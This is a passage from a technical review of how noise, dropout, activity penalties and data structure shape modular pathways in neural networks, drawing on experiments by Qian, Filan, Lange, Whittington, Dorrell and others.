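The agreement in timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a network's loss under noise includes its ordinary misfit, which also shrinks as the data grow. A separated network might have a lower loss only because it learned the four functions better. Reporting each network's loss with the noise on and off would show how much of the loss comes from the noise.

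A proper control would fix the wiring of two networks by hand. One would have four separate pathways of eight units per layer. The other would have the same number of units and of connections per unit, but those connections would be assigned at random after the first hidden layer, so that the pathways cross. Researchers would train each layout under both penalties, to the same noise-free loss, and then add noise. If separation itself protects against noise, the network with four pathways should do better under either penalty. If the protection comes entirely from the penalty, the crossed network should be just as robust when trained under the weighted-activity penalty. It might be hard to get the crossed network to fit the task equally well, but without a comparison like this the robustness claim has no direct test in graded networks.

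### Extrapolating from two quadrants

Separation might also help a network handle combinations of inputs that it never met in training. To test this, Qian and colleagues stopped asking how pathways arise and built them in. The networks learned functions of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]

where χ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ each take a single number. They compared three layouts. In the first, each input had its own group of units, and later layers combined the groups' outputs. The second was fully connected. The third, a bottleneck network, narrowed at the same point as the first but let both inputs reach all the early units. All three trained with ordinary weight decay and no noise, so any difference between them is an effect of separation and says nothing about what noise does.

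The first function was a two-dimensional bell curve,

f(x₁, x₂) = exp[−2(x₁² + x₂²)]

inside a circle of radius 1. The training examples came only from the two quadrants in which x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and the test examples from the other two. Every value of x₁ and every value of x₂ occurs in training, but no positive value ever occurs with a negative one.

The network with separate pathways did almost as well on the unseen quadrants as on the seen ones, while the other two did much worse. Its pathways had learned x₁² and x₂², up to a scale factor and a constant. Each pathway therefore supplies 0.25 at the unseen point (0.5, −0.5), as it does at the seen points (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The later layers receive the same sum, 0.5, and return the correct value, 0.37. The bottleneck network's weaker performance shows that narrowing alone doesn't produce this result.

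Qian and colleagues also varied the training region from a thin fan around the line x₁ = x₂ to the whole disc. The separated network typically learned the right function once the fan covered half the disc (the two-quadrant case). The other two networks approached it only as the fan grew to cover nearly the whole disc. In a further test, the researchers drew χ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ from sine waves with random frequencies and phases, and split the inputs into random patches for training and testing. The separated network again did well on the unseen patches, so its success does not depend on the symmetry of the bell curve.

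In all these tests the designers chose a layout that matched the form of the function, so the network never had to learn which inputs to keep apart. Qian and colleagues did not train a fully connected network on the same two quadrants under the weighted-activity penalty or under noise. That experiment would show whether learned separation brings the same benefit. With only two inputs, the network should need a manageable amount of data to separate them.

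Another experiment used the original task with four functions and added fully connected layers after built-in pathways, to see where the nonlinear computation would happen. The pathways could have passed their inputs through unchanged and left that computation to the later layers. When the pathways were one layer deep, the later layers did part of it. With two or more layers, the pathways mostly computed the functions themselves, and adding more fully connected layers made no difference. Qian and colleagues have no theory for this, but it suggests that separate pathways can matter even when the rest of the network is not separate.

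### A second solution that fits the same data

The separated network did not always find the bell curve. In about 2 or 3 of 20 runs it fitted the training quadrants correctly but produced a ridge across the unseen ones. A simple version of this solution has pathways that compute x₁|x₁| and x₂|x₂|, which are the squares with the sign of the input restored, and later layers that compute

χ(s) = exp(−2|s|)

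The network gives the right answer when the inputs have the same sign, because the sizes of their squares add. When the signs differ, the sizes subtract. At (0.5, −0.5) they cancel, so the network returns 1 instead of 0.37.

This solution is also consistent with the training data, and a network's starting weights and the course of training determine which of the two it reaches. In the tests with fans of different widths, Qian and colleagues averaged the middle ten of 20 runs, leaving out the five best and the five worst, because the rare failures had very large losses. Their averages therefore describe a typical run, but the failure rate of 10 to 15 per cent matters more to anyone relying on a single network.

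Theory helps to explain the ambiguity. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model which adds up separate parts can extrapolate to new combinations under certain conditions. Three of the conditions are that the training region is connected, each part is one-to-one, and any function applied to the sum is known and invertible. The two-quadrant task meets none of these because the quadrants touch only at the origin, squaring gives 0.5 and −0.5 the same value, and the network has to learn χ. The paper addresses a harder problem, recovering the factors from images, so a network may still extrapolate on this task.

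Here the freedom to learn χ seems to matter most. If χ were fixed at exp(−2s), the data from the two quadrants would determine each pathway on either side of zero up to a constant, and continuity would force the constants to agree, so no ridge would be possible. Extending the training region slightly past the axes would also help, since the false solution is already wrong there. At (0.5, −0.1) it returns 0.62, while the bell curve is 0.59. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, proved a related result, that plain sums with no χ can extrapolate when the range of each input stays much the same and the features are not too strongly correlated.

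### Sample efficiency of modular architectures

If built-in pathways let a network infer the unseen combinations, they should also reduce the data it needs. Qian and colleagues hypothesize that the data required grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of factors, but they did not measure this.

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, had derived a stronger result in a simplified model that treats a network as a linear function of its parameters. In this model, the number of samples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with m, the dimension of the input. For a sum of modules that each see only b numbers computed from the input, the derived number does not depend on m, provided the task has the same form. However, the proof assumes more than mb parameters, and the result applies when the training values outnumber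 the parameters, so the data must still grow at least in proportion to m, which is far slower than exponential growth.

In practice, the advantage was hard to obtain. Boopathy and colleagues trained networks on sums of sine waves, each varying along its own direction in the input space. Modular networks with random starting weights needed more data than ordinary ones, even though their layout suited the task. They did better than ordinary networks only after a separate procedure used the training data to choose a promising starting direction for each module. These directions worked nearly as well as starting from the true ones, which suggests that the difficulty lies in finding the right direction for each module. Even with the procedure, the amount of data needed grew with the dimension. On a variant of the task in which each module depends on a distance instead of a direction, modular networks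 beat ordinary ones without the procedure, with a test loss of 0.56 against 1.30, and the procedure lowered their loss to 0.39.

Separate inputs are not enough to keep the computation separate either. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave image-generating networks the horizontal and vertical position of a spot in separate units and trained them to draw the spot. They left all positions in one region of the image out of training. The networks could not draw a spot there and usually drew several, blended from training images that shared one of the two coordinates. The later layers had mixed the coordinates. Giving each coordinate its own set of learned image patterns did not solve this until a penalty kept those patterns simple.

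The same networks also learned to combine the coordinates when the training images included stripes, each showing one coordinate alone. For images N pixels wide, the number of training examples needed grew roughly as N³ with spots alone, but only in proportion to N when stripes were included. This is a large saving with just two factors, but it came from examples that already separated them. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) likewise found that vision models needed a greater variety of combinations, not just more data, to handle unseen ones.

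Modules require less data if a learner can learn them once and reuse them. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) analyses modules learned in one setting and recombined in another, and finds that the number of samples needed depends on the size of the new circuit built from them. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) learns a set of components across many tasks and then infers which combination a new task requires. Inferring the combination takes far fewer samples than searching for it. Qian and colleagues propose a similar division of labour for the brain. Evolution would handle the exponentially hard problem of discovering how the world divides into parts, and development would build the resulting pathways before the individual starts to learn. Their experiments test these two stages separately. In one set, training ends once the network has found its pathways,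 and in the other, the network starts with pathways designed for it. Qian and colleagues did not reuse pathways that had formed under noise or the penalty on a second task.

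## Dropout in image classifiers: separate functions or duplicate units

Dropout is the only strong noise within units that has been common in ordinary training. The error it introduces grows with a unit's activation, so in theory it can favour separate pathways, and Qian and colleagues' small regression network formed four modules when trained with it. Image classifiers are a harder test because nobody designed their usual tasks to have independent parts. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used networks that are small by current standards, but no newer work seems to have replaced them.

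### Clusters in the weights

Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons, networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, to classify small grey images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each network had four hidden layers of 256 units. Some networks trained with dropout, which set each activation to zero with probability 0.5. All trained for 20 passes through the data, then for another 20 while pruning removed the weakest connections, leaving 10 per cent of the weights.

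The researchers then divided each network into ten clusters and calculated the n-cut, which is low when little connection weight crosses between clusters. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered each shuffled network the same way. Each row of the table is an average over ten trained networks.

| Dataset | Dropout | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Test accuracy |
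|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7.14 | 7.40 | 98.4% |
| MNIST | Yes | 6.69 | 7.42 | 97.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 6.98 | 7.26 | 89.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 6.46 | 7.34 | 86.9% |

Dropout lowered the n-cut on both datasets by several times the spread between runs. The shuffled networks did not become easier to divide, so a change in the mix of large and small weights cannot explain the drop.

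The networks were still far from being split into separate circuits. The n-cut divided by the number of clusters is roughly the share of a cluster's connection weight that leads outside it. This share would be close to zero in a network with separate circuits. On MNIST, dropout reduced it from 71 to 67 per cent.

Dropout was not the source of the clusters either, since 19 of the 20 networks trained without it were more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffles. Most of dropout's effect also depended on pruning, which was not part of ordinary training. With 12 clusters, dropout lowered the n-cut on MNIST from 8.88 to 8.35 in pruned networks, but only from 10.02 to 9.97 in unpruned ones.

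Dropout also had little effect on the n-cut of networks that learned nothing. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on random pixels with random labels, which the networks could not learn, the n-cut after pruning was 9.31 with dropout and 9.34 without. Networks with shuffled weights have about the same n-cut.

The results for convolutional networks were less regular. These networks slide small filters across an image, and each node of the graph is a channel, the output of one filter. In small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, dropout made no difference before pruning. After pruning it lowered the n-cut from 10.46 to 10.27, but the shuffled networks averaged about 10.05, so the trained ones were less clusterable than chance. In VGG networks, which are deeper and were trained on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), dropout raised the n-cut from 8.19 to 8.84 before pruning. After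 pruning, dropout instead lowered it from 8.13 to 6.34, and all five dropout networks were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffles.

Six larger classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions of the same network. There was only one trained version of each, so this result doesn't show whether dropout affects clusterability.

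None of these datasets has known independent parts. Filan and colleagues made datasets with such parts by squeezing two images side by side into one. In the "same" version, both halves belonged to one class, and the network had to name it. In the "different" version, the two classes were unrelated, and the network had to give the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. This version rewards a network that processes each half separately and combines the results at the end.

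For digits, the pruned networks had an n-cut of 8.92 in the "same" version and 8.46 in the "different" version, while the shuffled networks had 9.04 and 9.18. For clothing, the pruned networks' n-cut was slightly higher in the "different" version (8.64 against 8.45), although the gap between pruned and shuffled networks was a little larger. A task with separable parts therefore seems to increase clustering relative to chance, but not reliably in absolute terms. These runs did not vary dropout, and an n-cut does not show whether the clusters matched the two halves. The natural test of the noise proposal in an image classifier would be to train on the "different" version with and without dropout and check whether each cluster uses only one half.

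### Near-copies instead of modules

Lange and colleagues proposed another reason for dropout's effect. They trained 270 networks to classify digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and discarded 21 that were less than 80 per cent accurate. The networks differed in regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Some had dropout at rates from 0.05 to 0.7, and others had an L1 or L2 penalty on the weights.

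Instead of using the weights, they scored how similar each pair of units was in function. They did this in four ways:

- how strongly the two activities vary together across images
- whether the two units react to the same small changes in the pixels
- whether they affect the same outputs
- whether the effect of one on the loss depends on the other

They calculated each score with and without rescaling, which gave eight measures. For each measure, they searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score Q.

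Lange and colleagues predicted that dropout would lower Q by spreading every function over many units. Instead, it raised Q more than either weight penalty did. The effect was clearest in the first hidden layer and for the measures based on inputs. But the number of groups hardly changed. They concluded that dropout makes the units within a group behave like near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one can supply similar information when another drops out. This duplication raises Q without dividing the network's functions any further.

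Near-copies may also explain the clusters in the weights. Because copies use the same inputs, pruning may tend to remove the same connections from each, leaving the surviving connections in blocks. That would explain why dropout's effect on perceptrons was so much larger after pruning.

The evidence for near-copies is indirect. With a fixed number of groups, Q can rise because units in the same group become more alike or because units in different groups become less alike. Only the first is duplication, and the growing contrast that Lange and colleagues describe is consistent with both. Poole and colleagues found that dropout makes activations less correlated, but this does not rule out near-copies, since the average correlation over all pairs can fall while units within a group become more alike.

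The mismatch between the input-based and output-based groupings is another reason to doubt that the groups are circuits. In a network with separate circuits, units that share inputs would also contribute to the same outputs. Much of the agreement among the output-based groupings was already present in untrained networks, so it did not come from training. However, a digit classifier may have no separate circuits to find, because every label depends on the whole image.

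### Six units with the same block pattern

A block pattern does not establish that a network has split its computation into separate functions, as a small linear example shows. The network copies two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, through six hidden units. In the factored version, units 1 to 3 each hold x₁ and units 4 to 6 each hold x₂. In the duplicated mixture, units 1 to 3 each hold (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and units 4 to 6 each hold (x₁ − x₂)/√2. In both versions, each output gives equal weight to the copies within a group, and the network copies its inputs perfectly.

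In both networks, units in the same group are perfectly correlated, and units in different groups are uncorrelated. The similarity table has the same two blocks for each network, and Q is 0.5, the maximum for two groups. With a squared loss, the other measures of Lange and colleagues also give these two blocks for both networks.

Duplication can also reproduce the rise in Q. Suppose the six units start as mixtures of x₁ and x₂, with directions spaced 30 degrees apart. The best grouping is then two groups of three, with a Q of about 0.04. If the units collapse onto two perpendicular directions, Q rises to 0.5 while the number of groups stays at two. Q is the same whether or not those directions match the inputs.

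Two kinds of test distinguish the networks. The first silences units and measures the error in each output. The second changes one input while holding the other fixed.

| Test | Factored | Duplicated mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Silence units 1 to 3: error in y₁ and y₂ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Silence unit 1 only: error in y₁ and y₂ | 0.11 and 0 | 0.06 and 0.06 |
| Fix x₁ and vary x₂: units that change | 4 to 6 | All six |

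The errors are mean squared errors. Silencing a whole group ruins one output of the factored network and damages both outputs of the other network. Silencing a single unit does little harm in either network, because two copies remain. The total error is the same in both networks, so a drop in overall accuracy would not distinguish them, and a test has to measure each part of the task separately.

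Whole groups of units can also duplicate each other. Either group alone could then produce the right answer, so only removing both would reduce accuracy.

Dropout trains a network to work with some activations set to zero, so a network trained with dropout may tolerate silenced units better than one trained without it, however its computation is organized. Replacing activations with ones from another input would therefore be a fairer way to compare the two than setting them to zero.

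### Does the objection reach the small regression network?

Qian and colleagues found pathways under dropout that may contain near-copies of units, but copies of mixed units would still depend on several inputs. In the duplicated mixture, every unit gives both inputs weights of equal size, so their method would count one module, not two.

Copies of more varied mixtures would not pass as separate pathways either. Suppose a layer contains four equal groups of exact copies, and the similarity between any two groups is 0.64, roughly the average for random weights. The gap after the fourth eigenvalue is then

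(1 − 0.64)/(1 + 3 × 0.64) ≈ 0.12

while the gap after the first is 0.88. The method would again count a single module.

The researchers also knew the independent parts of the regression task, so they could check that the network's modules matched them. This check isn't possible for the digit classifiers, so we can't infer from the regression result whether the classifiers' clusters are separate functions or copies.

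### What the clusters do

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early version of the clusterability study, tested a clothing classifier trained with dropout and pruning. It silenced a cluster's units in one layer and compared the damage with that from silencing each of 100 random sets of the same number of units in that layer. Some of these groups of cluster units mattered clearly more than the random sets, but many did not.

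The study then silenced pairs of important parts in different layers. If silencing the later part does no further harm once the earlier one is silent, the later part probably gets its information from the earlier one. Several parts of one cluster seemed to pass information to each other, as the parts of a circuit would. However, this analysis measured only overall accuracy and concentrated on parts that were important on their own. A part with a backup might not be important on its own, so the analysis would tend to miss duplicates.

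In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested more networks, including VGG networks trained with dropout, and also measured how much silencing a cluster damaged each class. Unusually important groups were more common among the clusters than among random groups, although the typical cluster was not always more important than a random group. There was almost no sign that clusters served particular classes, and silencing a cluster often damaged the classes more evenly than silencing a random group did.

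Hod and colleagues also generated images to excite all the units of a cluster at once. For most networks, these images excited clusters more strongly than random groups of units. The units in a cluster therefore seem to respond to related features, though the result would be the same if they were near-copies of one another. For clusters based on correlated activity, the result follows partly from the clustering method, since units whose activities rise and fall together should share a preferred image. The experiments did not compare networks with and without dropout, so we cannot tell from them whether dropout changed what the clusters do.

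In Béna and Goodman's two-group networks, the groups specialised only when they were almost unconnected. One of their tests holds one digit fixed, varies the other, and measures how similar a group's activity stays. The groups specialised more when they had few units, and less when the two digits were often the same. When both groups saw both digits, the number of units mattered most, and specialisation appeared around the size at which a single group could no longer recognise both digits. A network with plenty of units does not need to divide the work, even if its wiring is already divided. Dropout might encourage specialisation indirectly, because duplicate units leave fewer units for other functions, but Béna and Goodman did not vary dropout.

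Noise in the input worked against specialisation. With a constant image, specialisation dropped once, when the groups first exchanged information, and then stayed level. With fresh noise at every time step, it kept falling in densely connected groups, and fell most when the noise was strong. Each step brought new information about the digits, so the groups gained from continuing to share it. Noise can therefore favour communication between groups when combining their information helps to overcome the noise.

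In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) made separation an explicit training goal. They measured the share of a layer's squared weight that stays inside clusters. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier split into two clusters, this share was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split. They then arbitrarily divided the units into four equal groups and rewarded the network for keeping its weight inside them.

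To see what each group did, they ran the network with only that group switched on, then with only that group switched off. A group is sufficient for a class if the network still recognises the class with only that group on, and necessary if the network fails to recognise the class without it. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, one group was both sufficient and necessary for trucks. But groups also specialised in classes when the network was trained without the reward. In Gemma, a Google language model trained further on chemistry questions, the groups hardly specialised with or without the reward.

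Separation did make the circuits smaller. For each class, Golechha and colleagues removed every connection that was not needed and counted the remaining parameters. The circuits in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had on average 61 per cent more parameters than those in the clustered network. The reward acted against only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so deleting those connections cannot account for the difference. Smaller circuits should be easier to study, but the groups they belong to may still not do different jobs.

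The same switching test can count duplicate groups. Golechha and colleagues counted how many of the four groups in GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, could each predict a word alone. After ordinary further training, three or four groups could do so for a large share of the words. After training for separation, no group could predict the word alone in 80 per cent of cases, and in most of the rest only one or two could. Here greater separation came with less duplication between groups. The near-copies that Lange and colleagues describe lie within groups, so a network could have either kind of duplication without the other.

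### Does regularisation work by creating modules?

An argument from an AI safety forum places these findings in a larger theory, in which regularisation improves generalisation by making networks modular. Dropout can disable any unit, so training favours redundancy. According to the argument, redundant systems have to be modular, and modular networks perform better on new examples. L1 and L2 penalties would also create modules, because they discourage connections.

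The duplicated mixture has three copies of everything and no separate circuits, so redundancy does not imply modularity. The measurements by Filan and colleagues can test the rest of the argument. Each row of the table covers five pruned perceptrons, each trained on Fashion-MNIST and divided into 12 clusters.

| Training | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 8.69 | 9.03 | 89.4% |
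| Dropout | 8.11 | 9.13 | 86.7% |
| L2 penalty | 8.52 | 8.75 | 89.2% |
| L1 penalty | 9.94 | 4.59 | 88.7% |
| Clustered starting weights | 6.27 | 9.07 | 89.3% |

Contrary to prediction, the L1 penalty made the networks harder to divide than unregularised ones, and much harder than their own shuffled versions. Before pruning, it did lower the n-cut, from 9.88 to 8.41, but shuffling the weights lowered it further, to 7.21.

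The L2 penalty had a small effect in the predicted direction. Lange and colleagues had expected it to have no effect because it is symmetric under rotation, but it raised Q in their digit classifiers. These classifiers used ReLU units, for which the symmetry does not hold exactly, and the L2 penalty made their weights about as sparse as an L1 penalty did. The symmetry argument therefore does not reliably predict scores like Q in nonlinear networks, though a higher Q does not necessarily mean separate pathways.

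Accuracy did not follow the n-cut either. The dropout networks were easier to divide than the unregularised ones but less accurate on new images, at 86.7 per cent compared with 89.4 per cent. They overfit less, but only because dropout lowered accuracy on the training images even more, from 98.3 to 86.4 per cent.

The last row shows the most direct test, because the experiment changed the clustering itself. Filan and colleagues assigned the hidden units to ten groups at random, strengthened the starting weights within groups, weakened those between groups, and then trained as usual. The n-cut fell by more than a quarter but accuracy stayed the same, so clustering alone did not improve generalisation to new images of the same kind.

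The forum argument also covers generalisation to related tasks, which these experiments did not test. Built-in pathways helped the networks of Qian and colleagues handle unseen combinations of inputs, but those pathways, unlike ten random groups of units, matched the parts of the task.

A reader discussing the argument asked whether dropout might simply penalise connections. The reply was that units might instead add connections as insurance against losing an important input. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* had given much the same reason for expecting dropout to reduce clustering. The example of a Boolean node taking majority votes showed that the two effects can occur together.

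### Redundancy in larger models

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have trained larger models with and without dropout and compared their circuits, but recent work shows that redundancy is common in language models. Much of this work concerns attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, reports that researchers could remove 70 to 90 per cent of the heads in BERT, an early language model, with little loss of performance.

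Silencing one head at a time can miss this redundancy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a backup head in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to choose which of two names completes a sentence. While the main heads for this task are working, the backup adds only 0.07 to the model's preference for the right name, so removing only the backup would make it seem almost useless. After researchers remove the main heads, the backup's contribution rises to 0.21, while a random comparison head's stays near zero.

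*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes redundancy on a larger scale in the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2. When the model reasons step by step, several parallel pathways supply the same answer, each drawing on a different part of the text. Developers usually train large language models without dropout. If Llama-2 was trained this way, this kind of redundancy does not need dropout, and duplicate circuits in a language model would not be evidence that noise had shaped it.

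Redundancy also makes it harder to say which circuit a network uses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites an exhaustive search by Méloux and colleagues in small perceptrons trained on logical functions. The search found several circuits within a single network that each reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and the number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size. A group of units sufficient for a task may therefore be one of many, and these groups may overlap.

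## Separation that arises without added noise

Networks can also develop separate circuits, or something close to them, when no noise acts on their units. If a penalty on activity, a limit on connections or the structure of the training data can also produce this separation, separate circuits in an ordinary network are not evidence that noise caused them.

### The cost of keeping activations positive

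Biological neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing costs energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that these two constraints can be enough to give each factor of a task its own units in linear networks.

Their argument is about biases. Suppose two independent factors, x₁ and x₂, each average zero and range from −a to a, and a unit computes h = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + b. The factors sometimes both take the value that lowers h the most, so b must be at least a(|v₁| + |v₂|) to keep h from going negative. If each factor has variance s², the unit's mean squared activation with the smallest possible bias is

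(s² + a²)(v₁² + v₂²) + 2a²|v₁||v₂|

The first term depends only on the unit's total squared weight, not on how that weight is split between the factors. The second term is zero if the unit reads only one factor and positive if it reads both.

The same calculation explains why multiplicative noise favoured separation in the copying network with biases, except that larger activations in that network were noisier instead of using more energy.

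Separation also requires a penalty on weights. Without one, the network could reduce the activation penalty by shrinking all its activations towards zero and enlarging the weights applied to them. Activations must also be nonnegative, because otherwise the units need no biases and can mix the factors without increasing the penalty. Whittington and colleagues tested these requirements on a task with six independent factors. The network received a random rotation of the factors and had to produce random linear combinations of them, so neither the input nor the output showed the factors separately. A hidden layer of 188 units separated the factors only when all three constraints were in place.

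A penalty on the absolute size of the activations, which makes activity sparse, did not separate the factors. This fits the earlier calculation that Poisson-like noise, which also penalizes absolute activation, slightly favours mixing uniform inputs. The sparsity penalty did separate six categories when only one was present at a time, which matches the calculation for such inputs. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not separate independent factors either.

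Deeper networks, with five hidden layers of ReLU units, separated the factors in every layer when the inputs were a rotation of the factors. When Whittington and colleagues cubed each input after the rotation, only the later layers separated the factors. They suggest that a layer can do this only once its activity is roughly a linear function of the factors, which takes several layers if the inputs are distorted. They also found separation in variational autoencoders, but these networks add random noise to their central layer during training, so they are a poor test of whether separation arises without noise.

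### When the factors cannot take every combination of values

The bias argument assumes that both factors sometimes reach their extremes together. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) studied a linear autoencoder with the same ban on negative activations and the same penalties on squared activations and weights. They showed that whether its best solution separates the factors depends mainly on which combinations of values occur in the data, and therefore on whether this assumption holds.

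Two small datasets show the effect. In the first, the pair (x₁, x₂) takes the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a square, equally often. The second contains eight examples: (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) twice each, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) once each. It has no example at the corner (−1, −1). In both datasets, each factor averages zero and ranges from −1 to 1, and the two factors are uncorrelated.

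A mixed unit can hold x₁ + x₂ + b, or two separate units can hold x₁ + b₁ and x₂ + b₂. Because the factors are uncorrelated, the varying part of the activity adds the same amount to the total mean squared activity in both cases, and only the squared biases differ.

| Dataset | Lowest value of x₁ + x₂ | b² for the mixed unit | b₁² + b₂² for the separate units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full square | −2 | 4 | 2 |
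| One corner missing | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The mixed unit is less efficient with the full square but more efficient with the corner missing, because the two factors then never reach −1 together and a smaller bias is enough.

One mixed unit can't encode both factors by itself, so the network also needs some separate units. Suppose each factor starts with a squared weight of 1 in its own unit, and a tenth of that moves to a shared unit. With the corner missing, the total activity penalty falls from 3.5 to 3.4, while the squared output weights needed to recover both factors rise from 2 to about 2.02. Moving half as much would halve the drop in the activity penalty but cut the rise in squared weights to a quarter, so a small enough amount of mixing always lowers the combined penalty, however strong the weight penalty is. With the full square, moving a tenth raises the activity penalty from 4.0 to 4.2.

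The general condition compares the bias of every possible mixed unit with the biases its factors would need separately, and corrects for correlation. For two factors with mean zero, the best solution separates them if

(min[v₁x₁ + v₂x₂])² + 2v₁v₂⟨x₁x₂⟩ > (v₁ min x₁)² + (v₂ min x₂)²

for every pair of non-zero weights v₁ and v₂. Each minimum is the lowest value in the dataset, the angle brackets denote an average over it, and the sign of each factor is chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. If the inequality fails for even one pair of weights, at least one unit in the best network mixes the factors.

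The condition can also be stated geometrically. The factors separate if the smallest convex shape containing all the data points encloses a certain ellipse. For both datasets here, that ellipse is the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The full square encloses the circle. In the other dataset, the missing corner leaves an edge along x₁ + x₂ = −1, which passes 0.71 from the origin and so cuts through the circle. Removing a smaller corner, so that the edge stayed outside the circle, would not prevent separation.

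If every corner occurs, the best network separates the factors even when some combinations are much more common than others, so correlation alone does not cause mixing. Dorrell and colleagues generated many datasets and found that their condition predicted which ones led to mixing, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not. In one case, removing a single data point changed the best solution from separated to mixed.

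Nonlinear networks followed the same pattern, though less sharply. In one task, a network with 25 hidden ReLU units received a 9-by-9 image with a single bright pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and where in that region it lay. With penalties on activity and weights, each hidden unit responded to only one of the two answers. Without the penalties, units responded to both. Removing several combinations of the two answers from one corner of the training data brought the mixing back, but removing only one from the corner, or removing combinations along the diagonals, did not.

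Periodic signals give another example. A recurrent network that has to produce cos(t) and cos(2t) never has to output −1 for both signals at once, because cos(2t) is 1 whenever cos(t) is −1. The best linear network for this task mixes the two signals. If the ratio of the two frequencies is irrational instead, the signals come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the network separates them.

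The theory assumes that the network reproduces its inputs exactly, so a corner matters even if it rarely occurs. Dorrell and colleagues tested this with a square in which one corner had a probability of 1 per cent. The network separated the factors when the penalty on errors was heavy, but with a lighter penalty it mixed the factors and made errors on the rare corner. In practice, a network may therefore treat very rare combinations as missing.

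### A cheaper code that does not need separation

These proofs cover only hidden units that are linear functions of the factors. The published version of Whittington and colleagues' theorem about rotated inputs left out this assumption, and a later correction shows that the theorem fails without it. The counterexample uses the same code as the rotated copying network with paired ReLUs, which needs no biases. Every unit in this code depends on both factors, but when the two factors are uniform between −1 and 1, the mean squared activations add up to 2/3, half the minimum for any linear code with the same squared output weights.

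Paired units that each read only one factor also have an energy of 2/3, the lowest possible value. Energy therefore favours neither code, as with multiplicative noise.

*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) derives when such pairs are efficient. The most efficient code for a single non-negative variable uses two opposite sets of units unless the variable's probability of being zero exceeds its squared mean divided by its mean square. If the variable is uniform between 0 and 1 whenever it is not zero, it must be zero in more than 43 per cent of examples for a single set to be more efficient. Many ordinary variables should therefore be split between opposite units, which removes much of the bias that made mixing inefficient. The paper also extends the range condition to inputs that already mix the factors. If two factors enter along similar or opposite directions,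 the weight penalty favours aligning their codes in the hidden units too. This can reverse whether the best network mixes or separates the factors.

The evidence that energy costs lead nonlinear networks to separate their computation therefore comes only from experiments. ReLU networks separated under the constraints even though they could have used paired units, and the theory does not yet explain why.

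### Factored representations in transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, can separate the factors of their training data without any penalty on activity. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. They also used no weight decay, the usual penalty on weights.

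Five hidden processes generated each sequence. At every step, three of them each produced one of three symbols and the other two each produced one of four. The five symbols together determined a single token, the unit of text that a language model reads. The transformer saw each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations only as an arbitrary number, such as 347, which doesn't show that the token stands for five separate symbols.

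To predict the next token well, a model must track what the tokens so far imply about the hidden processes. Each process has a three-dimensional state, but its components are normalised, so two numbers describe what an observer knows about it. Five independent processes therefore need 5 × 2 = 10 numbers. A model that tracks every combination of states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Both representations give the same predictions when the processes are independent, so accuracy alone does not favour the smaller one.

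Shai and colleagues recorded the activations in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, and counted how many directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. The expected count was 10 for a factored representation and 135 for a joint one. The measured count began at about 100 in the untrained network and settled at 11. The residual stream in the main experiments had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

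The researchers also varied one process at a time, because a low count does not show that each process has its own directions. They held the symbols of the other four fixed and found the directions along which the activations changed. If the five sets share no directions, their dimensions should add up to their combined dimension. After training, the sum was 14 and the combined dimension was 12, so the sets were nearly but not completely separate. A direct measure of overlap also fell for all ten pairs of processes, though only in the two main directions of each. Much of this structure was already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings used about 12 directions, the number needed to represent the five symbols separately.

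In another experiment, the transformer again learned a factored representation even though the processes were not fully independent. They formed a chain in which each process depended on the symbols of those before it. Given the tokens, each process could still be tracked separately without losing information.

#### Noise that makes factoring worse

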